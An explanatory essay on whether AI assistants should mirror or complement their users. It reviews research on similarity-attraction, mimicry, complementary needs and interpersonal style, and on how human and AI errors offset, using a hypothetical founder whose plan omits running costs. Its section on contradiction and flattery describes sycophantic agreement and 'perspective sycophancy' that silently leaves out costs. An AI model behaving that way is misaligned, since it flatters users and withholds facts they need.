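# Should an AI Assistant Mirror Its User or Complement Them?

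## What an assistant can mirror or complement

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which have learned from a very large body of text how to continue a conversation. A few lines of written instruction can make the same model chatty or terse, bold or cautious. Many assistants also adjust to the person using them, drawing on earlier conversations or stored notes about that person. Developers, and to some extent users, can therefore choose whether an assistant mirrors its user, by behaving as the user does in some respect, or complements the user, by supplying what the user lacks in some respect. Most of the confusion about which is better comes from not specifying the respect in question.

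In a hypothetical case, a confident founder is about to launch a phone app that transcribes business meetings and asks an assistant to tighten the launch plan. The founder writes in short, excited sentences, decides quickly, and believes that a new company should grow first and worry about profit later. The plan budgets $150,000 for advertising and assumes 5,000 subscribers paying $10 a month, but it leaves out the cost of running the app. Two earlier plans left it out too, and the founder has never noticed.

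Suppose four assistants get this request. The first copies the founder's tone, so its reply is short and excited, with the advertising schedule cut from three pages to one. The second copies the founder's personality, so it takes the lead, moves the launch two weeks earlier and skips the spreadsheet. The third copies the founder's opinion and replies, perhaps in a flat, formal tone, that growth comes first and the plan is ready. The fourth adds information about costs. Each subscriber brings in $10 a month but costs the company $11, made up of $7 for computing, $3 for app-store fees and $1 for customer support. At 5,000 subscribers, the company loses $5,000 a month before salaries, and more advertising increases the loss.

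An assistant can combine these replies. It could write the cost analysis in short, excited sentences. It could also agree with the founder about growth in that analysis, and suggest a higher price instead of a smaller launch.

### Four dimensions

The four replies differ along four dimensions. Manner is the assistant's tone, vocabulary, pace, warmth and assertiveness. Personality is the steadier pattern in what it does, such as how much initiative it takes and how much it fusses over detail. Opinion is what it holds to be true or worth doing. The fourth dimension, knowledge and typical errors, covers what each party knows and where each tends to go wrong, and it includes the founder's missing costs. A blind spot is an error or omission that a person makes repeatedly without noticing, such as the founder leaving the same gap in three plans. An assistant that sees only the current plan can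 still catch the gap, but it can't tell that the gap is a habit.

Most researchers in this area describe personality using the Big Five, a set of traits that psychologists measure by questionnaire. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) describes openness as curiosity and creativity, conscientiousness as being organised and diligent, extraversion as sociability and energy, agreeableness as warmth and a readiness to cooperate, and neuroticism as a tendency towards anxiety and distress. In its experiment, 150 people planned a trip with a chatbot. Rahman and Desai scored user and chatbot on all five traits and measured their similarity by the straight-line distance between the two profiles, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each trait. This single number can hide an important difference. An assistant that matched the founder on four traits but was far more conscientious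 would count as fairly similar, even though conscientiousness is the trait most likely to make it bring up the running costs. Rahman and Desai also analysed each trait separately.

Another scheme describes how people behave towards each other on only two axes. Warmth runs from friendly to cold or quarrelsome, and dominance runs from taking control to following someone else's lead. The founder is warm and dominant. The two schemes overlap a good deal. *PsychAdapter*, a method for making language models write in the style of a given personality, treats warmth and dominance as the extraversion and agreeableness axes rotated by 22.5 degrees.

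Developers can set personality and opinion separately, at least roughly. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) instructed OpenAI's GPT-5 to be extroverted or introverted and, independently, to argue for or against a proposition such as higher taxes on the rich. A thousand people in Britain then each discussed a topic with one of these versions for a few minutes. To check that the instructions worked, the researchers had GPT-5 judge 50 simulated conversations, and it identified the assigned personality in 47 and the assigned opinion in all 50. But when the model filled in a Big Five questionnaire, the instruction to be extroverted also raised its scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. A developer who wants to copy only a user's extroversion may therefore change the assistant's other traits too.

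It often helps to sort these qualities into manner and judgment. Judgment covers an assistant's claims, evaluations and recommendations. It includes opinion and draws on knowledge. Personality involves both manner and judgment. Friendliness is mostly a matter of manner, but an assistant that shares the founder's impatience with detail will leave things out, which changes what it recommends.

### Three meanings of complementarity

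Researchers use the word "complementary" for at least three different things, and each would give the founder a different assistant.

In research on behaviour between people, "complementary" describes behaviour that responds to the other person's. *Attachment Manifestations in Daily Interpersonal Interactions* gives the principle that warmth tends to invite warmth and dominance tends to invite submission. In this sense, the complement to a warm, commanding founder is a friendly partner who goes along with the plan and doesn't bring up its costs.

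Management researchers usually think of complementing in terms of skills and needs. In *Complementary and Supplementary Fit*, Cable and Edwards call the fit between a person and an organisation complementary when one provides what the other wants, as when a firm hires someone with a skill it is short of, and supplementary when the two resemble each other, for instance in their values. By this definition, the founder gets an assistant that can do accounts, which is much closer to what the plan needs. But the definition depends on what people want, which can differ from what they need. Cable and Edwards studied 963 employees of water agencies and relied on the employees' own perceptions of what they desired and received, on the premise that people can react to a shortfall only if they are aware of it. People are not aware of their own blind spots, and the founder did not want a cost analysis,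 so a questionnaire about unmet wants would not have revealed the need for one.

In research on decisions that people and AI systems make together, "complement" concerns accuracy and errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "complementary performance" for cases where a person and an AI system together are more accurate than either alone. This is possible only if their errors don't fully overlap. Suppose the founder and an assistant each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about a business, and each gets 80 right. If they miss the same 20, they never disagree, and comparing answers gains them nothing. If they miss entirely different ones, they disagree on 40 questions, and one of them is right on each. The disagreement rate, or the share of questions they answer differently, is zero in the first case and 40 percent in the second, although each is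 equally accurate in both.

Someone still has to pick the right answer in those 40 cases. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds the condition that each party should be right more often when it is more confident. The founder, who is confident but wrong about costs, does not meet it there. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) says that a less accurate partner can still improve the joint result if the gap in accuracy is not too large. The gap can be larger when the two partners' answers are less correlated. The paper also warns that people may find advice useless when it differs too much from their own views.

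An assistant whose skills differ from its user's can still make the same errors. It may know far more accounting than the founder and still take the plan's list of expenses as complete. It would then complement the founder in the management researchers' sense while sharing the mistake that causes the company to fail.

### Contradiction and flattery

Complementing someone is different from contradicting them. The founder's plan leaves out the app's running costs, but the founder never claimed there were none. An assistant that supplies the figure complements the founder, even though the result is bad for the plan. An assistant that argued against advertising would be contradicting the founder, and it could do that for poor reasons and still overlook the running costs.

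*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) classifies replies to a claim by whether the model agrees with the user and whether its answer is correct. Agreement with a true claim is called genuine, and agreement with a false one sycophantic, as when a user believes that 18 minus 12 is 5 and the model also answers 5. Disagreement can likewise be correct or incorrect. The paper counts only questions that the model gets right under a neutral prompt, because a model that does not know the answer may just be making the same mistake as the user.

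Sycophancy in an assistant is a tendency to agree with or flatter a user when accuracy or the user's interest calls for something else. Everyday usage is narrower. The dictionary entries that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects mostly describe insincere praise of powerful people by someone who hopes to gain from it. For an assistant, the behaviour and its effect on the user matter, not the motive. If the founder is right that businesses want the app, an assistant that says so is mirroring an opinion without being sycophantic. An assistant can also flatter without mirroring, for example by calling the founder brilliant while showing that the business loses a dollar a month on every subscriber.

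The hard cases lie in between. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, treat sycophancy as excessive mirroring and accept that deciding how much mirroring of viewpoints is excessive requires a value judgment. They distinguish agreement from perspective sycophancy, in which a model adopts the user's way of looking at a subject, possibly without endorsing any particular claim. For example, an assistant could discuss the founder's whole plan as a question of how fast to grow, saying nothing false but never mentioning the costs. The grid from Vennemeyer and colleagues scores only stated claims, so it can't capture omissions like this, which account for many blind spots.

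### What studies measure

Whether an assistant is "better" for its user depends on the outcome a researcher measures. Usual outcomes include how much people like the assistant, how far they trust it, whether it changes their opinions, how accurate their decisions are, and how good the finished work is. Rahman and Desai measured people's impressions by asking them to rate the chatbot on perceived intelligence, enjoyment, human likeness, trust, likeability and their intention to adopt it. Bansal and colleagues measured accuracy on reviews and law-school admission questions with known answers.

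A result on one outcome does not carry over to another. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, people rated an assistant as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but changed their own opinion more after talking to one that disagreed. The researchers assigned the assistant's side of the argument at random, so a shift towards that side is not evidence that people's opinions became more accurate.

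Something similar happens in human teams. Gibbard, Griep and colleagues (2017), in *One Big Happy Family?*, surveyed 128 people in 46 teams at three points in time. Members who felt alike tended to rate one another as more effective. Scores for the team's output were higher where members felt that each added something the others lacked. The highest output came from teams with a strong sense of these differences and at least a modest sense of being alike. The sample is small and the study relies on members' perceptions of their teams, so it cannot establish that a mix of skills caused the better work. Still, the results are a reason not to treat members' ratings of one another and scores for team output as interchangeable.

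The founder would run into the same problem. Right after the conversation, the founder might well give a higher rating to the assistant that called the plan ready, even though the company's bank balance six months later would show that the one that did the sum was more useful. Even accuracy is an imperfect measure here, because it can be scored only on questions with known answers, and a launch plan as a whole has no known answer.

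### Three positions

For personality alone, *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) lists published evidence both that people do better with machines like themselves and that they do better with machines unlike themselves. Across all four dimensions, there are three broad positions on how to build an assistant. The first is to mirror the user, on the grounds that people like and trust those who resemble them and so are more willing to work with them. The second is to complement the user, because a partner with the same gaps won't fill them. The third is to adapt the assistant's manner to the user but keep its judgment independent. An assistant built this way would write to the founder in short, excited sentences and still point out that each $10 subscription costs $11 to serve.

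## The case for mirroring: people like and trust those who resemble them

People tend to like those who resemble them, a finding psychologists call similarity-attraction. They trust the people they like, tell them more, and go back to them more often. An adviser who has someone's trust, knows the whole story and sees the person regularly can give better help. If users respond to software roughly as they respond to people, the argument goes, an assistant should resemble its user. *Mimicry and expressiveness of an ECA in human-agent interaction*, a study of animated characters that talk with people, applies the first part of this reasoning to machines by testing whether a character that copies its user's behaviour becomes more likeable.

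For the founder with the meeting-transcription app, the argument favours an assistant that writes in short, excited sentences and believes in growth. The founder would warm to it, show it the bank statements as well as the launch plan, and still be using it a year later. A cleverer assistant would do less good if the founder stopped opening it after a week. Each step is a causal claim, and the evidence that resemblance leads to liking is much better than the evidence that it leads to openness or continued use.

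### Byrne's invented stranger

The evidence begins with a procedure that the psychologist Donn Byrne developed in the 1960s. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes, such as whether they approved of smoking or enjoyed gardening. They then read a questionnaire that a stranger had supposedly completed. In fact, the researchers had written the answers to agree with the participant's on a chosen share of the items. The larger that share, the more participants liked the stranger. Since the researchers set the level of agreement, and participants had no face, voice or charm to react to, the agreement itself must have caused the difference.

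Byrne's explanation was that agreement is rewarding. In *The Effects of Perceived and Actual Similarity on Romantic Relationship Formation*, the psychologist Annika From (2025) summarises his view that people who share our opinions validate them, and that we come to associate the resulting good feeling with those people. Disagreement, by contrast, causes anxiety and confusion. The rival explanation is that similarity provides information about a person. Most people think their own views are sensible, so they infer that a stranger who shares those views is probably sensible too, and perhaps honest and intelligent.

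Montoya and Horton (2013), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect*, tested the two explanations against each other by pooling 240 laboratory studies. The effect depended on what proportion of attitudes matched, how central those attitudes were, and how salient the information was, but not on how many attitudes the participant learned about. This pattern mostly fitted the information account. The result for central attitudes is the easiest to interpret, because a shared religion reveals more about a stranger's character than a shared interest in gardening.

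An assistant's agreement is informative only if it could have disagreed. Byrne's participants didn't know that someone had written the stranger's answers to match their own. An assistant set up to share its user's opinions is much like that stranger, since it would have agreed with the founder whatever the founder believed. Its agreement therefore isn't evidence of good business sense, even if the founder likes it for that reason.

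### What happens once people meet

Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, combined 460 effect sizes from 313 laboratory and field studies of two kinds of similarity. Actual similarity is how alike two people are when measured, usually by comparing their answers about themselves. Perceived similarity is how alike one of them feels they are. Both were correlated with attraction, with an average of .47 for actual similarity and .39 for perceived similarity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

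The average for actual similarity combines correlations that fall steeply as people have more contact. *Perceived, not actual, similarity predicts initial attraction in a live romantic context* (Tidwell, Eastwick and Finkel, 2013) gives a correlation of .59 when the two people had not interacted, .21 when they had interacted for up to a few hours, and .08 in existing relationships, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The share of the variation in attraction that goes with similarity, which is the square of the correlation, therefore falls from about 35 percent to 4 percent and then to less than 1 percent. The correlation for perceived similarity did not change with the amount of contact.

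A supporter of mirroring can reasonably reply that people choose their partners and friends. Couples are more alike than chance would predict, especially in background. If very different people rarely get together, a study of existing couples will include few such couples, and similarity will seem to matter less than it does.

Speed-dating largely avoids this problem because the organisers decide who meets whom. Tidwell and colleagues had 187 students go on four-minute dates with 11 or 12 people each. Across 26 measures of personality, attitudes, interests and background, actual similarity had an average effect on romantic liking of .005, which is almost zero. In a second analysis, which allowed for some people being more popular or easier to please than others, the effect was .020, statistically detectable but still tiny. When the researchers compared participants' ratings of themselves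 with their ratings of their date, trait by trait, the effect was .050. When they directly asked participants whether they and their date seemed to have a lot in common and similar personalities, it was .75.

That last number is easy to read too much into. Participants answered both sets of questions straight after the date, and one of the questions about liking was whether the two "had a real connection", which is close to asking whether they had a lot in common. People may also have concluded that they were alike because they enjoyed the date.

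Tidwell and colleagues also criticize a well-known 1970 study in which Byrne and two co-authors sent pairs of students on a short date and found that similar pairs liked each other more. The researchers had told each pair beforehand whether they matched on many attitudes or few, which may explain part of the result.

Humberg, Gerlach and colleagues (2023) found even less support for the idea in a larger speed-dating study, *Is (Actual or Perceptual) Personality Similarity Associated With Attraction*, which analysed 940 three-minute dates among 397 single people in Germany. Attraction did not depend on how well the two people matched on any of the Big Five traits, whether the researchers used each person's self-description or the other's impression. They did not test the general feeling of being alike, so their result doesn't contradict the .75.

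Their paper also explains why earlier studies may have overestimated the effect of similarity. Researchers usually measure similarity by subtracting one person's score from the other's. Suppose that everyone prefers attractive partners and that most people rate themselves as fairly attractive. Unattractive partners will then be both further from the rater's own score and less popular, so similarity will seem to matter even though only attractiveness does. Humberg and colleagues instead modelled attraction as a function of both people's scores and found that it was not highest where the scores matched.

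Romance may be a poor guide to what people want from a working partner. The short-interaction studies in the 2008 meta-analysis included some on job candidates and ordinary acquaintances, so the founder's first reaction to an assistant may be closer to their .21 than to the .005 from speed-dating. An assistant also states its opinions outright, which a speed-dater might not do in four minutes, so the founder would at least notice the agreement.

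### Long relationships

Research on established couples is the nearest human comparison for an assistant that someone uses for years. From and her co-authors reviewed 339 articles on whether similar couples are happier or stay together longer. Of 364 results on actual similarity, 61 were clearly positive, and most were mixed. For perceived similarity, 41 of 83 were positive. Studies with better statistical controls found fewer benefits. These counts don't measure the size of the effect, and Dolan (2025), in *Similarity in long‑term romantic couples probably matters less than we think*, reports that many of the studies could have detected only fairly large effects. Those studies could have missed a small benefit of being alike.

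Politics may be an exception. PsyPost's *Why opposites don't attract* describes research in which couples were happiest when they saw themselves as close in political orientation. But for traits such as kindness, relationships were best when people rated both themselves and their partner highly. If that holds for assistants, matching is the wrong aim for many traits. A user who is curt and impatient may still prefer an assistant that is neither. Similarity might matter for the founder's belief in growth, which is at least partly a matter of values, but the missing running costs are not a matter of values.

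Perceived similarity seems to support mirroring better than actual similarity does, since its link with attraction survives long acquaintance. But happy couples may look for things they share, in which case the good relationship causes the feeling of similarity. Experiments can separate cause from effect, but few have studied established couples. In one that From describes, people read a scenario suggesting that their partner had different values from theirs. Most then felt less satisfied with the relationship, but those who saw it as an important expression of who they were rated it more highly. From also ran a laboratory experiment that gave couples feedback on how similar they were. The feedback changed how similar they felt, and couples reacted badly when told they were dissimilar. Yet neither actual nor perceived similarity was reliably linked to relationship quality.

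If assistants follow the same pattern, resembling the user will matter most in the first days, when the user has little else to judge the assistant by. After six months, the founder will know whether the assistant's forecasts came true and whether it remembers what it was told. A defender of mirroring can fairly answer that the founder's first days with the assistant determine whether they keep using it that long. But this only supports similarities that a new user notices, such as tone. It gives no reason to copy the founder's habit of skipping the spreadsheet, which might take months to show.

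### Copying gestures and words

A separate line of research, on people who copy each other's behaviour, is more relevant to tone. *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated* (Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton, 2023) describes a 1999 experiment by Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh as a landmark. Seventy-two students each spent 15 minutes discussing photographs with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The partner copied the posture and mannerisms of about half the students and sat in a neutral position with the others. The students who were copied liked their partner more, by a little over half a standard deviation, and found the conversation smoother.

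In another experiment, Chartrand and Bargh found that people copy strangers without noticing. FORRT's *The chameleon effect*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat their work, in which participants copied smiles but not foot-shaking or face-rubbing. Oomen and Genschow, in *Possibilities of imitation*, likewise find the evidence mixed or preliminary for most of the factors that are supposed to make people imitate more or less. These doubts are about when people copy others, but for an assistant it matters more whether people like being copied.

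Trzmielewska, Duras and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Control Condition Design in Mimicry–Liking Link Research*, pooled 18 comparisons and found a large average effect of mimicry on liking, 0.85 of a standard deviation, which varied a lot between studies. They suspected that the comparison group was part of the reason. In many of the studies, including Chartrand and Bargh's, the partner who did not copy sat nearly still, which people may find odd. They ran an experiment with 538 people and several comparison groups. Participants liked an interviewer who copied them more than one who sat still or kept repeating the same movements. They did not like the copying interviewer any more than one who moved at random, or one who held a conversation without instructions about movement.

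On this evidence, copying is better than being stiff but no better than behaving normally. Wicher and colleagues suggest that responding to another person's movements may be enough, even without copying them. They also point out that the partners in these experiments always know whether they are supposed to copy, and may be warmer when they are copying. Virtual reality gives researchers more control, because software can do the copying. *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* reports two such experiments. It calls the effects of being mimicked fragile and urges caution about the view that imitation always creates rapport.

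Too much copying can also backfire. Wicher and colleagues conclude that there may be a "sweet spot" in how much people copy each other, and that people dislike those who copy them if they notice it. An assistant that repeats its user's pet phrases in writing runs an obvious risk of being noticed, because the user can scroll up and compare.

The study closest to a chatbot's situation tested mimicry of words instead of gestures. In *Temporal Aspects of Mimicry and Costs of Mimicry*, Hipsz, Muniak and colleagues (2026) had an interviewer talk to 204 people by video for ten minutes about close relationships and self-esteem. The interviewer repeated participants' own words back to them for the first five minutes, the last five, the whole conversation, or not at all, saying only "yes" and "I understand". Afterwards, self-esteem on a scale from 1 to 4 averaged 2.77 among people whose words were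 repeated early, 2.31 among those whose words were repeated late, and 2.60 among those whose words were not repeated. Only the difference between early and late repetition held up after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that timing matters, but it doesn't establish that repetition harms people, and it found no clear benefit for the person whose words were repeated.

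### From liking to effective help

The remaining premises are that liking brings trust and openness, and that these make help more effective. Some research on mimicry supports them. Wicher and colleagues describe an experiment with corporate interviews in which participants answered faster and received better evaluations when the interviewer copied their gestures. Hipsz and colleagues cite a study in which people were more willing to let a lawyer represent them if the lawyer had mimicked them, and other studies that link mimicry to successful psychotherapy. But they also cite work in which people lied more to someone who mimicked them, which counts against the premise about openness.

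Many of the benefits in this literature go to whoever does the copying. A waitress who mimicked her customers received tips about twice as large, and a shop assistant who did so sold more cosmetics. The customers may have enjoyed themselves more, but these results don't show that they got better meals or more suitable cosmetics. The company that sells an AI assistant is in the waitress's position, and the user is in the customer's. The company benefits from continued use even when the advice is too poor to benefit the user.

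Liking is also only weakly related to behaviour. Montoya, Kershaw and Prosser (2018), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the relation between interpersonal attraction and enacted behavior*, combined 309 effect sizes and found a correlation of .20 between how much people said they liked someone and how they behaved towards that person. The behaviours included smiling, eye contact, laughing and standing close. Other research links several of these to trust and rapport, but they are different from following good advice or sharing bank statements.

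Actual similarity has a correlation of .21 with liking after a short interaction, and liking has a correlation of .20 with behaviour. If similarity affects behaviour only through liking, the expected correlation between similarity and behaviour is the product of the two, .042, which accounts for about 0.2 percent of the variation. The figures come from different sets of studies, so this is an illustration and not an estimate. The true relationship could be stronger if similarity also helps in other ways, such as making communication easier. It could also be negative if a partner who resembles the user has the same gaps.

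Liking is also a weak measure of help because it can rise for reasons unrelated to merit. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* reports an experiment in which mimicry raised people's liking for someone from 3.66 to 4.92 on a seven-point scale. The increase was about the same whether that person had behaved well or badly. A developer who chose the assistant users liked more could therefore reject one that gives better advice because the other is better at mimicry.

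The argument for mirroring is most plausible when it concerns openness, though blind spots limit it even there. A founder who trusts an assistant may tell it about debts, doubts and quarrels with investors, all of which it can use. But even a trusting founder can't disclose a cost they have never noticed. They might still share the two earlier launch plans, and the assistant could then spot the habit if it didn't have the same one.

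## The case for complementing: a partner who supplies what the other lacks

A founder may trust an assistant enough to show it everything and still get no help with the running costs, because the assistant may overlook them too. The case for complementing starts from this problem and consists of two arguments that people often treat as one. The social argument is that people choose each other, or get on better, when each supplies something the other lacks. The argument about errors is that two people who make different mistakes can reach a better answer together than either would alone. One argument could be true and the other false, and they lead to quite different assistants.

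### Winch and the needs of spouses

In the 1950s, the American sociologist Robert Winch argued that people look for the spouse who promises to satisfy their psychological needs best, and that this tends to be someone whose needs differ from their own. He accepted that most people choose from among those of their own race, religion and class. The needs could differ in two ways. A need could be strong in one spouse and weak in the other, as when only one of them likes giving orders. Or two separate needs could fit together, as when a person who likes looking after others marries a person who likes being looked after.

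Winch tested the theory on 25 childless couples, all students at Northwestern University and their spouses, who had been married for less than two years. His team interviewed them about their needs, took their life histories and asked them to make up stories about ambiguous pictures. Raters then scored each person's needs. Winch (1955), in *The Theory of Complementary Needs in Mate-Selection*, reported on 388 correlations that the theory predicted between husbands' and wives' scores. In three of the five sets of ratings, far more correlations came out as predicted than chance would explain. In the other two, based on the life histories and the picture stories, the correlations clustered around zero, supporting neither complementarity nor similarity. Winch concluded that most of the evidence supported his theory. However, the 388 correlations were not independent because they all came from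 the same 25 marriages, and a few unusual couples could shift dozens of them at once.

Other researchers soon tried a standard questionnaire on larger samples. Charles Bowerman and Barbara Day gave it to 60 student couples in 1956 and found fewer correlations in the predicted direction than chance would produce. James Schellenberg and Lawrence Bee gave it to 100 couples and found that the partners' patterns of needs were positively correlated in 69 of them, the opposite of what Winch expected. Winch (1967), in *Another Look at the Theory of Complementary Needs in Mate-Selection*, replied that none of these studies closely repeated the original test, so the theory's standing remained undetermined. His objection was reasonable, because a questionnaire and a long interview may pick up different needs. But when Till and Freedman (1978), in *Complementarity versus Similarity of Traits Operating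 in the Choice of Marriage*, tested the theory on students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, their data strongly favoured similarity.

The largest body of evidence on how people pair up also goes against Winch. CU Boulder's *News flash* (2023) describes an analysis by the psychologist Tanya Horwitz and colleagues, who combined 199 studies of 22 traits and found "no compelling evidence" that opposites attract on any of them. Couples were most alike in traits such as political values, with a correlation of .58, and hardly correlated at all on extraversion. The researchers also examined 133 traits in almost 80,000 British couples and found a handful of small negative correlations, including one for being a morning or an evening person. These figures compare partners on the same trait, so they would miss a match between a need to give care and a need to receive it. They also don't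 measure how well the couples get on. But they suggest that users may not seek out a complementary assistant, if people choose assistants in roughly the way they choose spouses.

According to Winch himself, perhaps the gravest criticism of his theory is that it has no rule for which needs should go together, or whether a given pair should be correlated positively or negatively. Without such a rule, almost any couple can look complementary after the fact. Proposals for an assistant that "supplies what the user lacks" have the same problem. The founder lacks patience, an interest in accounting, doubts about growth and a figure for running costs. An assistant could supply any of these, but only the figure for running costs is certain to fix the plan.

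### The interpersonal circle

A narrower theory, about behaviour instead of needs, does have a rule. In 1951, researchers at the Kaiser Foundation arranged styles of behaviour around a circle, which psychologists now draw with warmth increasing from left to right and dominance from bottom to top. In 1969, the psychologist Robert Carson used this interpersonal circle to specify which styles fit together. In his model, a person's complement is equally warm and has the opposite level of dominance. Others, including Donald Kiesler, later developed the idea.

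Under Carson's rule, complementary partners are alike in warmth and opposite in dominance. If a style has warmth *w* and dominance *d*, both measured from the centre of the circle, its complement has warmth *w* and dominance −*d*. The founder, who is warm and dominant, might be at (1, 1), and the complement is at (1, −1), someone friendly and unassuming. A cold, domineering person is at (−1, 1), and the complement, at (−1, −1), is cold and withdrawn. Someone who is warm but neither dominant nor submissive is at (1, 0), so the best partner for them under this rule is someone with the same style.

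Markey and Markey (2007) explain in *Romantic ideals, romantic obtainment and relationship experiences* why such pairs should be happy. People feel most comfortable with partners who let them behave in their preferred way, which makes them feel validated and secure. Two dominant people may fight over control, and two submissive people may get frustrated because neither takes the initiative. Byrne also used validation to explain why people like those who share their opinions. In both theories, the ideal partner makes someone feel that they are fine as they are. The founder's launch plan needs to change, though their manner may be fine.

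### Opposites who feel alike

The psychologists Christopher Dryer and Leonard Horowitz tested Carson's rule in two studies, published in 1997 as *When Do Opposites Attract?* In one, 42 women each interacted with a partner who followed a script for acting either dominant or submissive. In the other, pairs of participants interacted without a script. In both, people were more satisfied when their partner complemented them, with one dominant and the other submissive. Because the script fixed the partner's behaviour in advance, a woman's enjoyment of the conversation could not have changed whether her partner was dominant or submissive.

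Dryer and Horowitz also found that satisfied participants saw their partners as similar to themselves, even though the satisfied pairs were the ones who differed in dominance. Both findings can be true because perceived similarity can differ from actual similarity. A dominant person whose partner goes along with everything gets the conversation they wanted, and may think the two of them see things the same way.

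This removes much of the supposed conflict between the two theories. People who are happy with a partner will tell researchers that they feel similar to that partner, while researchers who observe behaviour may find that happy pairs divide leading and following between them. As with the speed-daters, feeling similar may sometimes result from getting on well.

The two theories are still different, though. In Byrne's experiments the similarity came first, since the participants never met the stranger. Byrne also varied opinions, whereas Dryer and Horowitz varied dominance. The founder might be happiest with an assistant that shares the founder's opinion and lets the founder lead, and would probably call it a kindred spirit. If a developer asked users whether their assistant resembled them, the developer could not tell from the answers whether it was mirroring their behaviour or deferring to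 them.

### Couples

Markey and Markey compared what people want in a partner with what seems to make couples happy. They had 169 single students describe themselves and their ideal partner using the same 64 adjectives. The students wanted someone like themselves. The correlation between a person's own score and the ideal partner's was about .76 for warmth and .54 for dominance. The researchers then studied 106 couples who had been together for at least a year. Real partners were much less alike, with correlations of .14 for warmth and .13 for dominance, neither distinguishable from zero.

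They next divided the couples into three groups, according to how much love and how little conflict the partners reported:

| Quality of relationship | Correlation between partners in warmth | Correlation between partners in dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −.16 | .37 |
| Moderate | .09 | .02 |
| High | .35 | −.19 |

This is the pattern Carson predicted, and the differences between the top and bottom rows are statistically significant. But each group contained only about 35 couples, and only the .37, not the −.19, is distinguishable from zero by itself. The evidence that unhappy couples tend to be alike in dominance is therefore stronger than the evidence that happy couples tend to be opposites. This suggests that an assistant that copied the founder's bossiness would be a mistake, but it gives weaker grounds for making the assistant meek.

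*Affiliation and Control in Marital Interaction* (Cundiff, Smith and colleagues, 2015) reports two studies of what makes married couples happy. An earlier thesis on the same question, *Complementarity in marriage* (Cundiff, 2012), used self-descriptions and ratings by spouses and observers. In both works, spouses reliably matched each other's warmth but less reliably took opposite roles on control. Complementarity did not predict how angry or anxious people felt or how good their relationship was, but the partners' warmth and control did. More warmth and less control went with better relationships, and the two partners' contributions mostly added together.

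Under both accounts, a dominant user should get on well with a friendly assistant that isn't controlling, but the accounts differ on submissive users. Suppose another founder, hesitant and easily led, asks for help with the same plan. Under Carson's rule, the assistant should take charge. If the findings of Cundiff and colleagues carry over from marriage, the hesitant founder would also prefer a warm assistant that left the decisions to them. In that case, there would be no need to match assistants to users, at least on these two axes, because the same style would suit both kinds of user.

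Later research on couples in conflict supports complementarity, but only for warmth. In *Greater interpersonal complementarity during romantic conflict predicts enhanced relationship quality*, Dolan (2023) describes a study in which the psychologist Erica Slotter and colleagues filmed 180 couples, together for nine years on average, discussing an unresolved conflict for eight minutes. Four judges watched each recording and used a joystick to track each partner's warmth and dominance, and a computer logged its position every ten seconds. Partners tended to match each other's warmth and to take opposite roles on dominance. Couples who matched more closely in warmth were more satisfied and reported more trust, intimacy and commitment. Taking opposite roles on dominance was not linked to satisfaction, which surprised the researchers.

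The study is correlational, as Slotter points out, so happy couples may simply find it easier to return each other's warmth. Interpersonal theorists call matched warmth complementary, but by the definitions used for assistants it is mirroring. Partners differ only in the dominance part of Carson's rule, which has weaker support. The warmth part also needs a limit, because coldness invites coldness too. An irritable user might draw an irritable reply from another person, but nobody would want an assistant to respond that way.

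Nearly all of this research measures satisfaction. Even if Carson was entirely right about what would make the founder happiest, the founder could be satisfied without anyone noticing the missing costs. Markey and Markey do cite three studies, including the one by Dryer and Horowitz, in which complementary pairs also worked better together on various tasks. Smoother cooperation would be worth having, but the founder could have it and still not know what each subscriber costs.

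### Errors that offset each other

The argument about errors applies whether or not people enjoy each other's company. When two people average their estimates of the same quantity, their errors partly cancel if one guesses too high and the other too low, but not if both guess too high.

An exact formula describes how much they gain. Call the true value *T*, the individual estimates *x*, and their average *m*. The error in any estimate is the distance from the estimate to the average plus the distance from the average to the truth:

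*x* − *T* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *T*)

Squaring both sides gives:

(*x* − *T*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *T*) + (*m* − *T*)²

Now take the mean of each term across all the estimates. The middle term disappears, because the distances above an average and the distances below it always add up to zero. The last term is the same for every estimate, so it stays as it is. Rearranging what is left gives:

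(*m* − *T*)² = mean of (*x* − *T*)² − mean of (*x* − *m*)²

The squared error of the average equals the mean squared error of the estimates minus their spread, which is their mean squared distance from the average. Because the spread can't be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the mean squared error, which is what someone would get in the long run by choosing one of the estimates at random.

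Suppose the true value is 100 and the user estimates 120, an error of 20. The table shows what happens when the user averages this estimate with those of four assistants.

| Assistant's estimate | Average | Mean squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average | Average is wrong by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 119 | 362 | 1 | 361 | 19 |
| 115 | 117.5 | 312.5 | 6.25 | 306.25 | 17.5 |
| 85 | 102.5 | 312.5 | 306.25 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
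| 160 | 140 | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 | 40 |

Suppose the true value is 100 and the user estimates 120. Averaging that with an assistant's estimate of 118 gives 119, which is barely better. Estimates of 115 and 85 are equally accurate, since each is off by 15. But averaging the user's estimate with 115 gives 117.5, while averaging it with 85 gives 102.5. The second average is seven times closer to the truth because the errors partly cancel. In its simplest form, the argument for complementing is that, between two equally accurate assistants, the one whose errors differ from the user's is more useful.

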